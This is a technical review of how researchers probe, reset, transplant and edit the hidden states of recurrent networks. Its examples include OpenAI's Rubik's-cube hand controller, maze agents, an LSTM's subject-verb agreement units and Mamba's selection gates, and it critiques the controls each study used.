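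### Cube size in OpenAI's robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes LSTM controllers that OpenAI trained to operate a five-fingered robot hand. The controllers learned to turn a block to a requested orientation and to carry out the moves, chosen by ordinary software, that solve a Rubik's cube. Training took place entirely in simulation, where a procedure called automatic domain randomization varied the physical parameters from episode to episode. It widened their ranges as the controller improved, in the hope that the real world would be one more variation. On the physical hand, the best controller completed a full scramble of 43 flips and face rotations in two of ten attempts.

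To test whether the controller identified each episode's physics as it went along, they recorded its state at time-steps 1, 30, 60 and 120. A step lasted 0.08 seconds, so the last three recordings came at 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds. They studied four parameters: cube size, cube mass, gravity and the length of the time-step. For each parameter and recording time, they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict whether the parameter was above its average, and tested the probe on new environments.

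At step 1 the probes did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80% for cube size but only 50–60% for cube mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the controller stores what matters to its task, since increasing the cube's size makes a face harder to turn than increasing its mass does. The block controller held more information about mass than the Rubik's cube controller, which they attribute to the way it tosses the block to flip it.

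The mass result may be even weaker than it looks. The paper lists an average block mass of 78 grams, with masses drawn uniformly from 23 to 179 grams. If so, about 65% of the blocks were heavier than the stated average, so a probe that always answered "heavy" would have scored about 65%. Either the test sets were more balanced than this description suggests, or the mass probe did no better than a constant answer. The other three parameters have averages close to the middle of their ranges, so 50% is a fair baseline for them.

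The probe for cube size may not have detected memory at all. The controller's input includes noisy positions of the fingertips and the cube at every step. While the hand grips the cube, the distance from the fingertips to the cube's centre depends on the cube's size, so a probe could decode size from the hidden state of even a network without memory. The low accuracy at step 1 doesn't rule this out, because the fingers may not have closed around the cube by then. A probe trained on the current input alone would have shown how much of the 80% accuracy came from memory, but the paper does not report one.

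Recording at fixed times is suited to measuring how fast information builds up, but it mixes stages of the movement. The first flip of the Rubik's cube takes about five or six seconds, so at 4.8 seconds some hands have nearly finished it and others have further to go. If large cubes turn more slowly, a probe could identify them from how far the flip has progressed. Taking snapshots at an event, such as the end of the first flip, would remove that cue. The same step may also fall at different times in different episodes. The listed time-step lengths for the block task range from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, and if those are the intervals between the controller's decisions, step 60 comes after 3 seconds in some episodes and after 9 in others.

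Akkaya and colleagues also compared four block controllers trained on increasingly varied environments. At step 60, the accuracy of the cube-size probe rose with variety, from 0.68 through 0.75 and 0.79 to 0.83. They took this as support for the idea that varied training teaches a controller to infer its surroundings. But the first three controllers came from one training run, after 0.64, 4.37 and 13.76 days, and the fourth from a longer, larger-scale run, so the amount of training increased along with the variety.

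OpenAI could have made a cleaner comparison using another controller, which had trained for 13.78 days with the same settings but on a fixed range of environments chosen by hand. In simulation it did about as well as the third controller, averaging 42.5 consecutive successes against 40.5, but on the real hand it averaged 2.7 against 13.3. The published probe results do not include this controller. If they had shown that its state also predicted cube size less accurately than the third controller's, the likely reason would have been the difference in variety between their training environments.

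### The sum of h and c

The probes did not receive the complete state. Akkaya and colleagues added the hidden state and the cell state unit by unit and used the sum, z = h + c. Because h = o ⊙ tanh(c), each entry of this vector is

z = c + o · tanh(c)

and different pairs of h and c can give the same z. If a unit has c = 1 and a closed output gate, then h = 0 and z = 1. If it has c = 0.6 and an output gate of 0.745, then h = 0.4 and z is again 1. In the first case the unit contributes nothing to the current action, which the network computes from h. In the second it may contribute a good deal.

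A successful probe on the sum shows that h and c together contain the information, but not whether it had reached h or was still only in c. A failed probe is harder to interpret because the addition may have merged states that differed, which is another reason for caution about the mass result. Akkaya and colleagues could have given a probe all 2,048 numbers side by side, and then each vector of 1,024 separately.

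### Episodes that end early

An episode of the block task ends when the hand drops the block, and it yields no snapshots after that. The episodes sampled at step 120 may therefore be a biased subset of those sampled at step 1.

Suppose 1,000 episodes begin with equal numbers of large and small blocks, and by step 120 the hand has dropped 40% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. A probe that always predicts "small" would then score 60% on the remaining 300 large and 450 small blocks, up from 50% at the start, with no change in the controller's memory. Early endings can also lower accuracy if the hand mostly drops the largest and smallest blocks, which are the easiest to classify.

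Akkaya and colleagues guarded against this kind of bias when they timed successive flips of the cube, keeping only the trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, they explained, harder environments would drop out and even a controller that could not adapt would seem to improve. They mention no such restriction for the probe experiments. The bias is probably small for the best block controllers, since the one with 0.83 accuracy usually reached the maximum of 50 successes in simulation. The controller with 0.68 accuracy averaged only 21, so the two controllers' samples at step 60 may be less comparable than they seem.

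A researcher can guard against the problem by reporting how many episodes remain at each recording time and what share belongs to each condition. Repeating the analysis on only the episodes that last until the final snapshot also helps. This keeps the sample the same throughout, but the result then applies only to episodes that went fairly well.

### How precisely the state encodes size

A yes-or-no probe cannot show how finely a state distinguishes cube sizes. Akkaya and colleagues therefore divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins and trained a probe to assign a probability p_k to each. They measured how spread out these probabilities were by their entropy:

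H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 3 bits when all eight bins are equally likely, 2 bits when the probability is spread evenly over four of them, and 0 when the probe assigns all the probability to one bin. The average entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and eventually levelled off near 2 bits. For the block, whose size varied over a range of 18 millimetres, 2 bits is roughly equivalent to knowing the size to within a 9-millimetre band.

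They concluded that their controllers store only as much information as they need to act optimally. The plateau is weak evidence for that, mainly because they trained this probe only on snapshots from 4.8 seconds and then applied it to the whole episode. If the state later encoded size more finely, or along other directions, the probe could not have picked up the improvement, so its curve might well have flattened soon after 4.8 seconds whatever the controller went on to learn. For the yes-or-no predictions, they trained a new probe at each recording time. Doing the same here, or running a full cross-time test, would have shown whether the plateau came from the controller or the probe.

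There is also a difficulty with the measure. Entropy reflects how confident the probe is, whether or not it is right, and a probe that puts 97% on the wrong bin has a low entropy. It is safer to score the probability q that the probe gives to the correct bin. When the eight bins are equally common,

information about size in the state ≥ 3 − average of (−log₂ q)

This is a lower bound because a better probe might extract more.

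Even a real plateau may not reflect how precisely the task requires the controller to know size. The simulator added noise to the controller's observations, and part of that noise stayed constant for the whole episode, so more observations could not average it out. The controller may have stopped refining its estimate because its inputs provided no more information. To test whether the task's demands explain the plateau, one could train controllers on tasks that require finer or coarser knowledge of size and see whether the plateau moves.

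### Wiping the controller's memory

A separate experiment gave evidence that the controller *uses* its state. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the Rubik's cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. In some runs, they reset the recurrent state after the 10th and 30th flips. The next flip after each reset took significantly longer, and then the times fell again. The physics had stayed the same, so the delay must have come from losing the state. This delay was shorter than the one at the start of a trial, a difference they attribute to the cube already being in a good position in the hand.

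However, a reset erases any estimate of the cube's size along with everything else in the state, including whatever the controller has inferred about friction or its own joints and short-term information such as which way the cube was moving. The reset shows that the state as a whole is useful, and the probes show that size can be decoded from it, but neither shows that the controller uses this size information. To test this, a researcher could replace the controller's state while the hand manipulates a small cube with one recorded at the same stage with a large cube, then measure whether the fingers open too wide.

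Akkaya and colleagues came closer to this when they left the state alone and drew new physical parameters in the middle of a trial. Flips slowed and then sped up again, and the hand failed more often than after a reset. In their view, the controller was still acting in ways that suited the old physics. Selection may also have contributed, because a trial that reaches the tenth flip has probably drawn manageable physics, and the new physics may be harder. Redrawing the physics and resetting the state at the same moment would help separate these two explanations, because it would remove the outdated information but keep the risk of drawing harder physics.

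They observed informally that the physical hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with a face rotation for a while. They guessed that the controller had by then "forgotten" about flips, since the cube had barely moved for several seconds. Hidden-state snapshots would be a good way to test this. If the guess is right, a probe for the cube's physical properties should do worse on snapshots from the end of a long struggle than on snapshots from the beginning.

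### Transplanting a learned route

A more direct test is to give an agent the hidden state it would normally have to acquire through experience. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, using agents in a 10-by-10 maze. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its hidden state intact, so it can use what it learned on one run in the next. After exploring for a while, it settles into repeating one route.

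From then on, the hidden state also follows a loop, returning to almost the same values on every lap. After a small disturbance, it usually returns to the loop. A loop with this property is called a limit cycle. Li and colleagues found limit cycles in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and a newer design called Mamba. In two video games with many moving opponents, however, the state took much longer to settle after a disturbance.

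They wanted to know whether similar routes go with similar cycles. They represented each route as a grid of numbers that are highest along the route and fall off with distance from it, and summarised each cycle by its average state. Averaging over a lap avoids having to choose a time-step, but it also discards anything that cancels out over the lap, such as the difference between conditions in the rotating-memory example.

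To compare the states with the pictures, they used canonical correlation analysis. Let X hold the states and Y the pictures for the same set of routes. The method looks for a weighted sum of the state's units, with weights u, and a weighted sum of the picture's cells, with weights v, that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max over u and v of (uᵀ Σ_XY v) / √[(uᵀ Σ_XX u)(vᵀ Σ_YY v)]

Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices within each set, and Σ_XY is the covariance between the sets. After the best pair of sums, canonical correlation finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It can handle thousands of routes that differ in length, direction and shape at once, while a mean-difference vector compares two conditions.

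In every setting that Li and colleagues tested, the first ten correlations exceeded 0.7. As a control, they generated random states and adjusted each one to produce the same action as the trained agent. These states correlated strongly with the routes on about three dimensions and weakly on the rest, so the match involves more than the actions. It could still come largely from the observations, because they obtained the cycles by feeding recorded observations to the networks. Running the comparison on an untrained network with the same observations would have been a stricter control.

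Correlation also doesn't show whether the network uses a direction. To test this, Li and colleagues took the state of a GRU agent that had settled on its route, inserted it at the start of an episode, and measured how long the agent took to converge on the best path. In two further conditions, they replaced part of the transplanted state with random noise.

| State at the start of the episode | Most common convergence time |
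|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 steps |
| Complete converged state | about 50 steps |
| Only the most correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| The most correlated dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

Comparing the last two rows avoids a weakness of the masking tests on the Harlow agent, where the groups of units differed in size. Here, randomising most of the state did no harm, whereas randomising a small part of it removed the whole benefit, so the number of dimensions randomised cannot explain the result. The size of the disturbance might explain it, because canonical correlation analysis rescales its dimensions to a common spread, so the same amount of noise can move the network's actual state much further along one dimension than another. Random changes of equal length in the original state space would show whether it does.

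The contents of the transplanted dimensions are less certain. They may encode the route through this particular maze, as Li and colleagues believe, or they may put the agent into a general condition in which it stops exploring and heads for a goal. None of the four tests used a converged state from a different maze. If such a state sent the agent along the other maze's route, that would be strong evidence for a stored route. If it only shortened the search, that would support the more general explanation.

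### Interrupted flights

Transplants can also show whether a state has been damaged. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a supervisor takes over steering a simulated drone for 10 or 20 steps. Meanwhile, the drone's LSTM keeps updating its state from observations of a flight it isn't controlling. When the LSTM regains control, its state and the drone's position both differ from what they would have been without the takeover.

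The study separates these two effects with matched runs. Each interrupted flight is paired with an uninterrupted one that has the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the surrounding traffic. A third run replays the uninterrupted flight up to the step where control returns in the interrupted flight, then inserts the hidden state from the interrupted flight. At that step, the third run differs from the uninterrupted flight only in its hidden state, so any immediate change in steering must come from that difference.

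A transplant can show that the altered state changes behaviour, but not whether information was lost or re-encoded. A researcher can distinguish the two by retraining the probe on interrupted flights. Suppose a probe trained on uninterrupted flights accounts for 80% of the variation in the distance to the destination on uninterrupted flights and 40% after an interruption, while a new probe trained on interrupted flights reaches 70%. Most of the 40-point drop then came from a change of encoding. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of what the state lost, but they need checking because an interrupted drone flies a different path, on which the distance may be harder to infer.

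Interruptions made task variables harder to decode and raised the risk of collision after the handover. As an explanation, the paper proposes a feedback loop in which an altered state leads to different actions, which lead to different observations, which alter the state further. It also tests three new designs that process information about the override separately from information about the surroundings. All three kept more decodable information than the standard network, and the best had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions. The standard network had also trained with interruptions, so that exposure does not explain the gain. Better decoding may not be the cause either, because the new designs could also use the override signal directly to steer more safely.

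### Tasks whose required memory is known

Nobody knows how accurately a good controller for the robot hand has to represent the cube's size, so it is hard to say whether a probe's score of 60% is a failure. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) avoided this difficulty by building tasks whose rules determine what there is to remember.

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a small number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. In one task, the symbols are 0 and 1 and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state. It chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment draws one at random on the others. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine is in an accepting state, such as "even", and 0 otherwise. To choose symbols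 well, the agent has to keep track of the machine's state.

Allchin trained GRU agents with 128 units on these tasks and used a linear probe to predict the machine's state from the network's activations. He scored the probe by its recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state, so a constant answer scores 0 however unbalanced the conditions are, and a perfect probe scores 1. Reporting this score would have cleared up the doubt about the robot hand's mass probe.

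Allchin reports a "perception gap" when a GRU trained directly on the machine's states can represent them but the recovery of the reward-trained agents, averaged over five training runs, is below 0.5. Agents with such a gap may still carry a fair amount of information about the machine's states. If "even" and "odd" are equally common, a recovery of 0.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 70%. An average of 0.4 could also come from two runs that tracked the machine perfectly and three that did not track it at all.

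He tested 153 randomly generated automata and found gaps in 106. Of the 103 permutation automata, in which every symbol sends different states to different states, 86 had gaps. These automata preserve the effect of early inputs. In the even-odd machine, for example, a single early 1 still affects the final state. The other 50 automata can lose earlier information, as a machine that records only the latest symbol does at every step, and 20 of them had gaps.

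Allchin says an agent has a planning gap when its state contains the necessary information but it still plays badly. Reward alone would not have revealed which agents had this gap. The agent trained on a task that required the sequence to end in 1000 had one, since it earned only 41% of the best possible reward although its probe was 62 points more accurate than the majority answer. On a task based on the check digit in barcodes, the agent also earned little, but its probe was only 3 points more accurate than the majority answer.

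He also checked whether such agents use the information, on a similar task in which the sequence had to end in 101. He edited the network's activations along the direction the probe had found and counted how often the agent's choice changed as the automaton's rules predicted. Across five training runs, it did so 4% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, editing along the probe's direction had no more effect than editing along a random one.

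The count of 106 gaps depends on a linear probe, which might miss information stored in a nonlinear form, and on snapshots from the agent's own play. Because the agent picks half of the symbols, it may keep the machine in a few states, leaving the probe with few examples of the rest. The agent's habits can also make the machine's state easy to guess from the agent's latest choices, even if the network isn't keeping count. Allchin therefore repeated the analysis with a nonlinear probe, and with snapshots collected by feeding the trained networks random symbols.

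| Probe | Source of snapshots | Gaps | Original 106 that remain | Permutation automata with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Agent's own play | 106 | 106 | 83% |
| Nonlinear | Agent's own play | 103 | 103 | 83% |
| Linear | Random play | 112 | 102 | 90% |
| Nonlinear | Random play | 109 | 100 | 90% |

The nonlinear probe removed only three gaps, so nonlinear storage explains very few of them. Random play changed more, removing four of the original gaps and adding ten new ones with the linear probe. In those ten cases, the agent's own choices had probably made its state look more informative than it was. But the networks may simply have done worse on sequences unlike those they had produced in training, though half the symbols in training were random too.

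The task may also not require knowing the machine's full state. If two states offer the same chance of success and have the same best choices, an agent loses nothing by confusing them, but testing it with a probe for the exact state unfairly lowers its score. Allchin merged the states that had the same value and the same best choices at every remaining length of the episode, then rescored the agents, and the classification of all 153 automata stayed the same.

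## Singular and plural subjects in an LSTM language model

An English verb in the present tense has to agree with its subject in number, as in "the dog chases the cat" but "the dogs chase the cat". A language model that predicts a sentence word by word therefore has to carry the subject's number forward until it reaches the verb. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the singular noun "car" comes between the plural subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the latest noun would wrongly predict "greets". Linguists call an intervening noun that differs in number from the subject an attractor.

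In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues published an LSTM language model that usually gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, even across attractors. They trained the network, which has two layers of 650 units each, on Wikipedia text with no special training in agreement. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to follow the subject's number from word to word inside the network. Lakretz and colleagues looked for the individual units in the same network that carry this information.

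### Matched sentences

Lakretz and colleagues built most of their sentences from templates. In the most useful template, a short phrase with a second noun separates the subject from the verb, and each noun can be singular or plural. This gives four conditions: "the boy near the car greets", "the boy near the cars greets", "the boys near the car greet" and "the boys near the cars greet". Each condition had 600 sentences with varied vocabulary.

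In this template the subject is always the second word, the other noun the fifth and the verb the sixth, so aligning the snapshots by time-step also aligns them by event. When the network has just read "near", its current input is the same in all four conditions, so any difference between the singular and plural snapshots must come from memory of the subject. The second noun's number varies independently of the subject's, so a researcher can tell which noun's number a unit tracks.

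Giulianelli and colleagues worked mainly with natural sentences from a collection of about 1.5 million that Linzen and colleagues had extracted from Wikipedia. They could not match these sentences word for word, but they could select ones with exactly five words between the subject and the verb and an attractor three words after the subject.

### Reading the number at each word

Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes on pooled snapshots from every word of 1,000 sentences, labelling each snapshot with the number of the main verb. In the second layer, a probe on the cell state was 91% accurate for sentences in which the network later favoured the correct verb, and 65% accurate for sentences in which it did not. Probes on the hidden state were similarly accurate, at 90% and 62%. Closed output gates can keep information in the cell state out of the hidden state, but on average they hid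 little of the number in this network. Accuracy was lower in the first layer, at 76% and 58% for the cell state.

These pooled probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and less well in between. The network must have carried the subject's number across the gap to predict the verb correctly, so Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it encoded the number differently there. To check, they ran the cross-time test on the second layer's cell state, with the subject at step 0, the attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6.

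For sentences the network handled correctly, the probes from steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well on one another's snapshots. The probe from step 4 transferred best, while those from steps 0 and 6 transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network represents number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a "deep" form that lasts through the words that follow.

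Part of the surface form may just be the current input. The network has just read "boy" or "boys" at step 0, and "greets" or "greet" at step 6. A probe trained on those snapshots can rely on traces of the word that may be gone one step later. High accuracy at these two steps is therefore weak evidence of memory, as with the light in the corridor.

An attractor always differs in number from the subject, so after step 3 a probe could predict the subject's number by detecting the attractor's number and reversing it. Such a probe would be wrong at steps 1 and 2, when the latest noun is still the subject. The later probes did well on those earlier snapshots, so they cannot have relied much on the reversal. The diagonal of the matrix alone would not have ruled it out.

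The probes were less accurate on sentences that the network got wrong, even at steps 0 and 1, before the attractor appeared. At steps 4 and 5, after the attractor, their accuracy on these sentences fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues describe these later states as no longer containing information about number, but below-chance accuracy on a two-way choice suggests that the probes tended to classify them as states from sentences whose subject had the attractor's number.

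The early difference was measured on small test sets of 50 to 100 sentences each. With 50 sentences, an accuracy near chance is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Giulianelli and colleagues also sorted the sentences by outcome, so the two sets may differ in vocabulary or structure. If a subject were a rare noun, for example, the network might encode its number poorly and then choose the wrong verb. The problem would still begin at the subject, but the early difference would be better evidence of which sentences are hard than of how the network loses a number it had stored.

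### Correcting the state at the subject

Since the trouble seemed to start at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues changed the state there. They paused the network after the subject, applied a trained probe to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and compared the probe's prediction with the correct number. They then moved each state a little way in the direction that reduced the probe's error and let the network read on. For a logistic probe with weights w, trained with the usual error measure, the change is

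h_new = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and p is the probability of "plural" that the probe computes from h. If the probe is already confident and right, y − p is close to zero and the state hardly moves. The largest changes go to the states that the probe misreads.

One of the paper's examples begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the change, the network gave the incorrect verb "suggest" a score of −5.698, slightly higher than the −5.753 it gave the correct verb "suggests". With the change, "suggests" scored −5.691 and "suggest" −6.436. If these scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, the correct verb went from slightly less likely than the wrong one to about twice as likely. The scores of the words in between changed by less than 0.03.

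On the agreement test of Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the same sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the original ones, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The test is small, so the first gain amounts to about three of the 41 original sentences, and the second to about 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences, nine for each original. The gain on the nonsense sentences is better evidence, though the nine versions of each original share its structure and so are not independent cases.

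The method also relies on being given the subject's correct number, so it isn't a way for the network to fix its own mistakes. It is more convincing as a test of whether the network *uses* what the probes found. The edit came several words before the verb and could affect the verb only by persisting through the network's own updates. The probes also stayed more accurate at later steps, even for the gates, which were not edited directly. Giulianelli and colleagues do not report two controls that would have made the case stronger: pushing the state towards the wrong number, which should lower accuracy, and pushing it equally far in a random direction.

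### Two units that carry number over a distance

A probe that reads 650 units at once does not show how many of them matter. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often it still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. These two second-layer units were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced the network's accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

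| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
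| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |

The damage is worst when the two nouns differ in number, as we would expect if another part of the network supplies the number of the latest noun. The last two rows also suggest this. Adding "kindly" puts the verb further from its subject, but the intact network does better, perhaps because the verb is also further from the misleading noun.

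The results depended heavily on the choice of test sentences. On the natural sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Testing only on that mixture of sentences would have revealed the plural unit, 776, but missed the singular unit, 988. Lakretz and colleagues report that the key findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights and with other settings.

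The gates of these units open and close much as in the earlier example of a cell that holds one value for ten steps. In "the boys near the car greet", unit 776 clears its cell at "boys" and writes a strongly negative value. Its input gate is mostly closed over "near the car", so the singular noun "car" cannot overwrite that value, and its output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's output weights to plural verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the negative value gives a positive product, which raises the score of "greet".

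Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. When the subject is plural, its input gate stays closed, which should leave little in its cell. This would explain why removing the unit does no harm in those sentences.

The input gates depart from this scheme on the word right after the subject, where they are lower but not fully closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car doors", the second noun determines the number, so a unit that closed its gate right after "car" would keep the wrong number.

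The gates need a signal that marks when the subject has arrived and when the verb is due. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the hidden state how deeply the current word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. One of the units with a large weight in this regression, unit 1150, has a cell value that stays positive from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Compared with all the other connections into the same gates, its weights to the forget gates of the two number units are exceptionally positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and its weights to their input gates are exceptionally negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). While unit 1150 is active, it pushes both number units to keep their stored values and block new input.

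That makes unit 1150 a good candidate for the controller, but it probably does not work alone. When Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit in turn, accuracy fell to chance for the number units but not for unit 1150. Removing the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did. The difference was clear for singular subjects (p < 0.001) and marginal for plural ones (p = 0.052).

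### The number of the latest noun

Ablating any one unit did not impair the network on easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues therefore expected other units to encode the subject's number too, though these units might lose it when another noun appeared. They trained a linear probe on snapshots taken at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988, and tested it at each of the other words.

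They scored the probe by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots its hits against its false alarms as the decision threshold changes. There is an easier way to think about it. Take one snapshot from a sentence with a plural subject and one from a sentence with a singular subject. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the plural one the higher "plural" score, counting ties as half:

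AUC = P(score of a plural snapshot > score of a singular snapshot) + ½ P(equal scores)

If three plural snapshots score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three singular ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the probe orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0 means the probe orders every pair the wrong way round, which takes as much information as ordering every pair correctly. The measure suits cross-time tests because it needs no threshold. If all the scores rise by the same amount between one word and the next, accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply while the AUC stays the same.

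Lakretz and colleagues ran this test only on sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. Probes on unit 776 or unit 988 alone kept a high AUC throughout. The probe on the rest of the network did well through "near the", then fell to an AUC of about zero around the second noun. These other units encode the number of the latest noun, which is the subject at first and later the second noun, whose number was always the opposite. Their code did not change, so the probe would have stayed accurate on "the boys near the cars" and "the boy near the car", where the nouns agree.

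The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of sentences. If a set of units encodes only the latest noun's number, a perfect probe trained at the subject and tested at the second noun will score an AUC of 1 when the two nouns always agree, 0.5 when all four conditions are equally common, and 0 when the nouns always disagree. A researcher could interpret these scores as a lasting memory, a lost memory and a reversed memory, although the units encode the same information in each case.

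In the rotating-memory example, a reversed reading had a different cause. The old information was still there, but its direction had rotated. To distinguish between the two causes, a researcher can train a new probe for the subject's number at the second noun, using all four conditions. The new probe will succeed if the memory has rotated, but will perform at chance if the units have switched to the latest noun. Training it only on sentences whose nouns differ in number would not distinguish between the causes, because the number of either noun then determines the other's.

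Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units in the second layer that track the number of the latest noun. They called these short-range number units, to distinguish them from the long-range units 776 and 988. A probe could read the subject's number from each of the ten at the subject with an AUC above 0.9, but the AUC fell to zero once a noun of the other number had appeared. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten units did (1,000 groups, p < 0.01). The masking tests on the Harlow agent lacked this kind of size-matched control.

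When the network chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units still almost always encoded the correct number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the short-range units had outweighed them. Giulianelli and colleagues found that in failed sentences a probe decodes the wrong number from the state after the attractor. Both findings could hold despite the apparent conflict, because a probe on the whole layer also draws on short-range units, which could change its output while units 776 and 988 still encode the correct number. If so, a probe restricted to those two units should decode the correct number even in failed sentences. Alternatively, the long-range units may sometimes encode the wrong number in natural sentences, which are messier than templates.

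### What a single snapshot would have suggested

If an analyst had recorded the network only at the subject, all twelve number units would have differed between "the boy" and "the boys", along with any other units that respond to the words themselves. The analyst would naturally have concluded that the network spreads number over many units and that no single unit is important. Ablation on easy sentences would have seemed to confirm this, leaving no reason to single out units 776 and 988.

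The analyst's conclusion at the second noun would have depended on which conditions they compared. The table shows what happens if the units behave exactly as Lakretz and colleagues describe.

| Snapshots compared after the second noun | Units 776 and 988 | The ten short-range units | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the car" | differ | no difference | Two units hold the subject's number |
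| "the boys near the cars" and "the boy near the car" | differ | differ in the same direction as at the subject | Twelve units hold the subject's number |
| "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the cars" | differ | differ in the opposite direction | Ten of twelve units have changed their code |

Only the first comparison gives the right answer about the subject, because it keeps the second noun the same. Even an analyst who made that comparison would have missed the ten units that help the network with most ordinary sentences, and would not have known that units 776 and 988 matter less when the verb comes straight after its subject.

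### The states of newer language models

Both studies describe one LSTM design trained on English, and work from the same period suggested that agreement could be harder in other languages. In Basque, a verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) trained an LSTM to predict the number of each. It was right 87.1% of the time for the subjects of transitive verbs, compared with over 99% in earlier work on general English sentences. Their probes tentatively suggested that the network relied on local cues.

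Most large language models since then have used the transformer architecture, which has direct access to earlier words and does not carry a single state forward. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) extended the search for agreement units to these models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the scores of probes for sentence structure did not predict how well a model handled subject–verb agreement. Probes designed to be unrelated to syntax could sometimes predict performance on a single task.

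Recurrence has returned in state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Recent studies of Mamba's state have looked at phone numbers, word lists and whole sentences rather than at agreement, but they raise the same questions about writing and protecting information. Each Mamba layer updates its state by a rule of the form

h(t) = e^(Δ(t)A) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t)

where A is negative and the network computes Δ(t), the selection gate, afresh for each word or word fragment. An LSTM has separate gates for keeping and writing, while here Δ controls both. With A = −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds almost nothing, whereas a Δ of 3 keeps only 5% and gives the new input a large weight. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that the size of Δ, word by word, aligns with how long people take to read each word.

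Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied what happens when the gate is set badly. They gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look for, then a phone book with hundreds of entries for one model and more than a hundred for the other, and asked for that person's number at the end. In principle, a model needs to store only one entry. Adding the word "target" just before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

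Yarden and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to store the answer or had stored it but failed to retrieve it. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and recorded the state after the models had processed the target entry. Probes identified the correct profession more accurately, and in earlier layers, when the prompt contained the marker. So the models stored less of the answer in the state when the prompt had no marker.

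They then swapped gate values between the two versions, only at the ten digits of the target number. With the gates from the marked prompt, the model did almost as well on the unmarked prompt as on the marked one. With the gates from the unmarked prompt, its accuracy on the marked prompt dropped to the level of the unmarked one. Scaling the gates up at those digits brought accuracy close to perfect, and scaling them down brought it close to zero. The swap works in both directions, whereas the correction at the subject in the LSTM was tested in only one. The swap also changes how strongly the model writes without supplying any part of the phone number.

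The gates fail because the context they need often arrives too deep in the network. In the LSTM, a gate reads the previous hidden state directly, so unit 1150 can make a number unit keep its value at the next word. A Mamba layer computes Δ from its representation of the current word alone, which must pick up the relevant context in the layers below. Without the marker, probes could not fully distinguish a target entry from the others until nearly ten layers in, and the gates reflected the difference only several layers later. By then, the computation had often already passed the layers whose updates mattered most.

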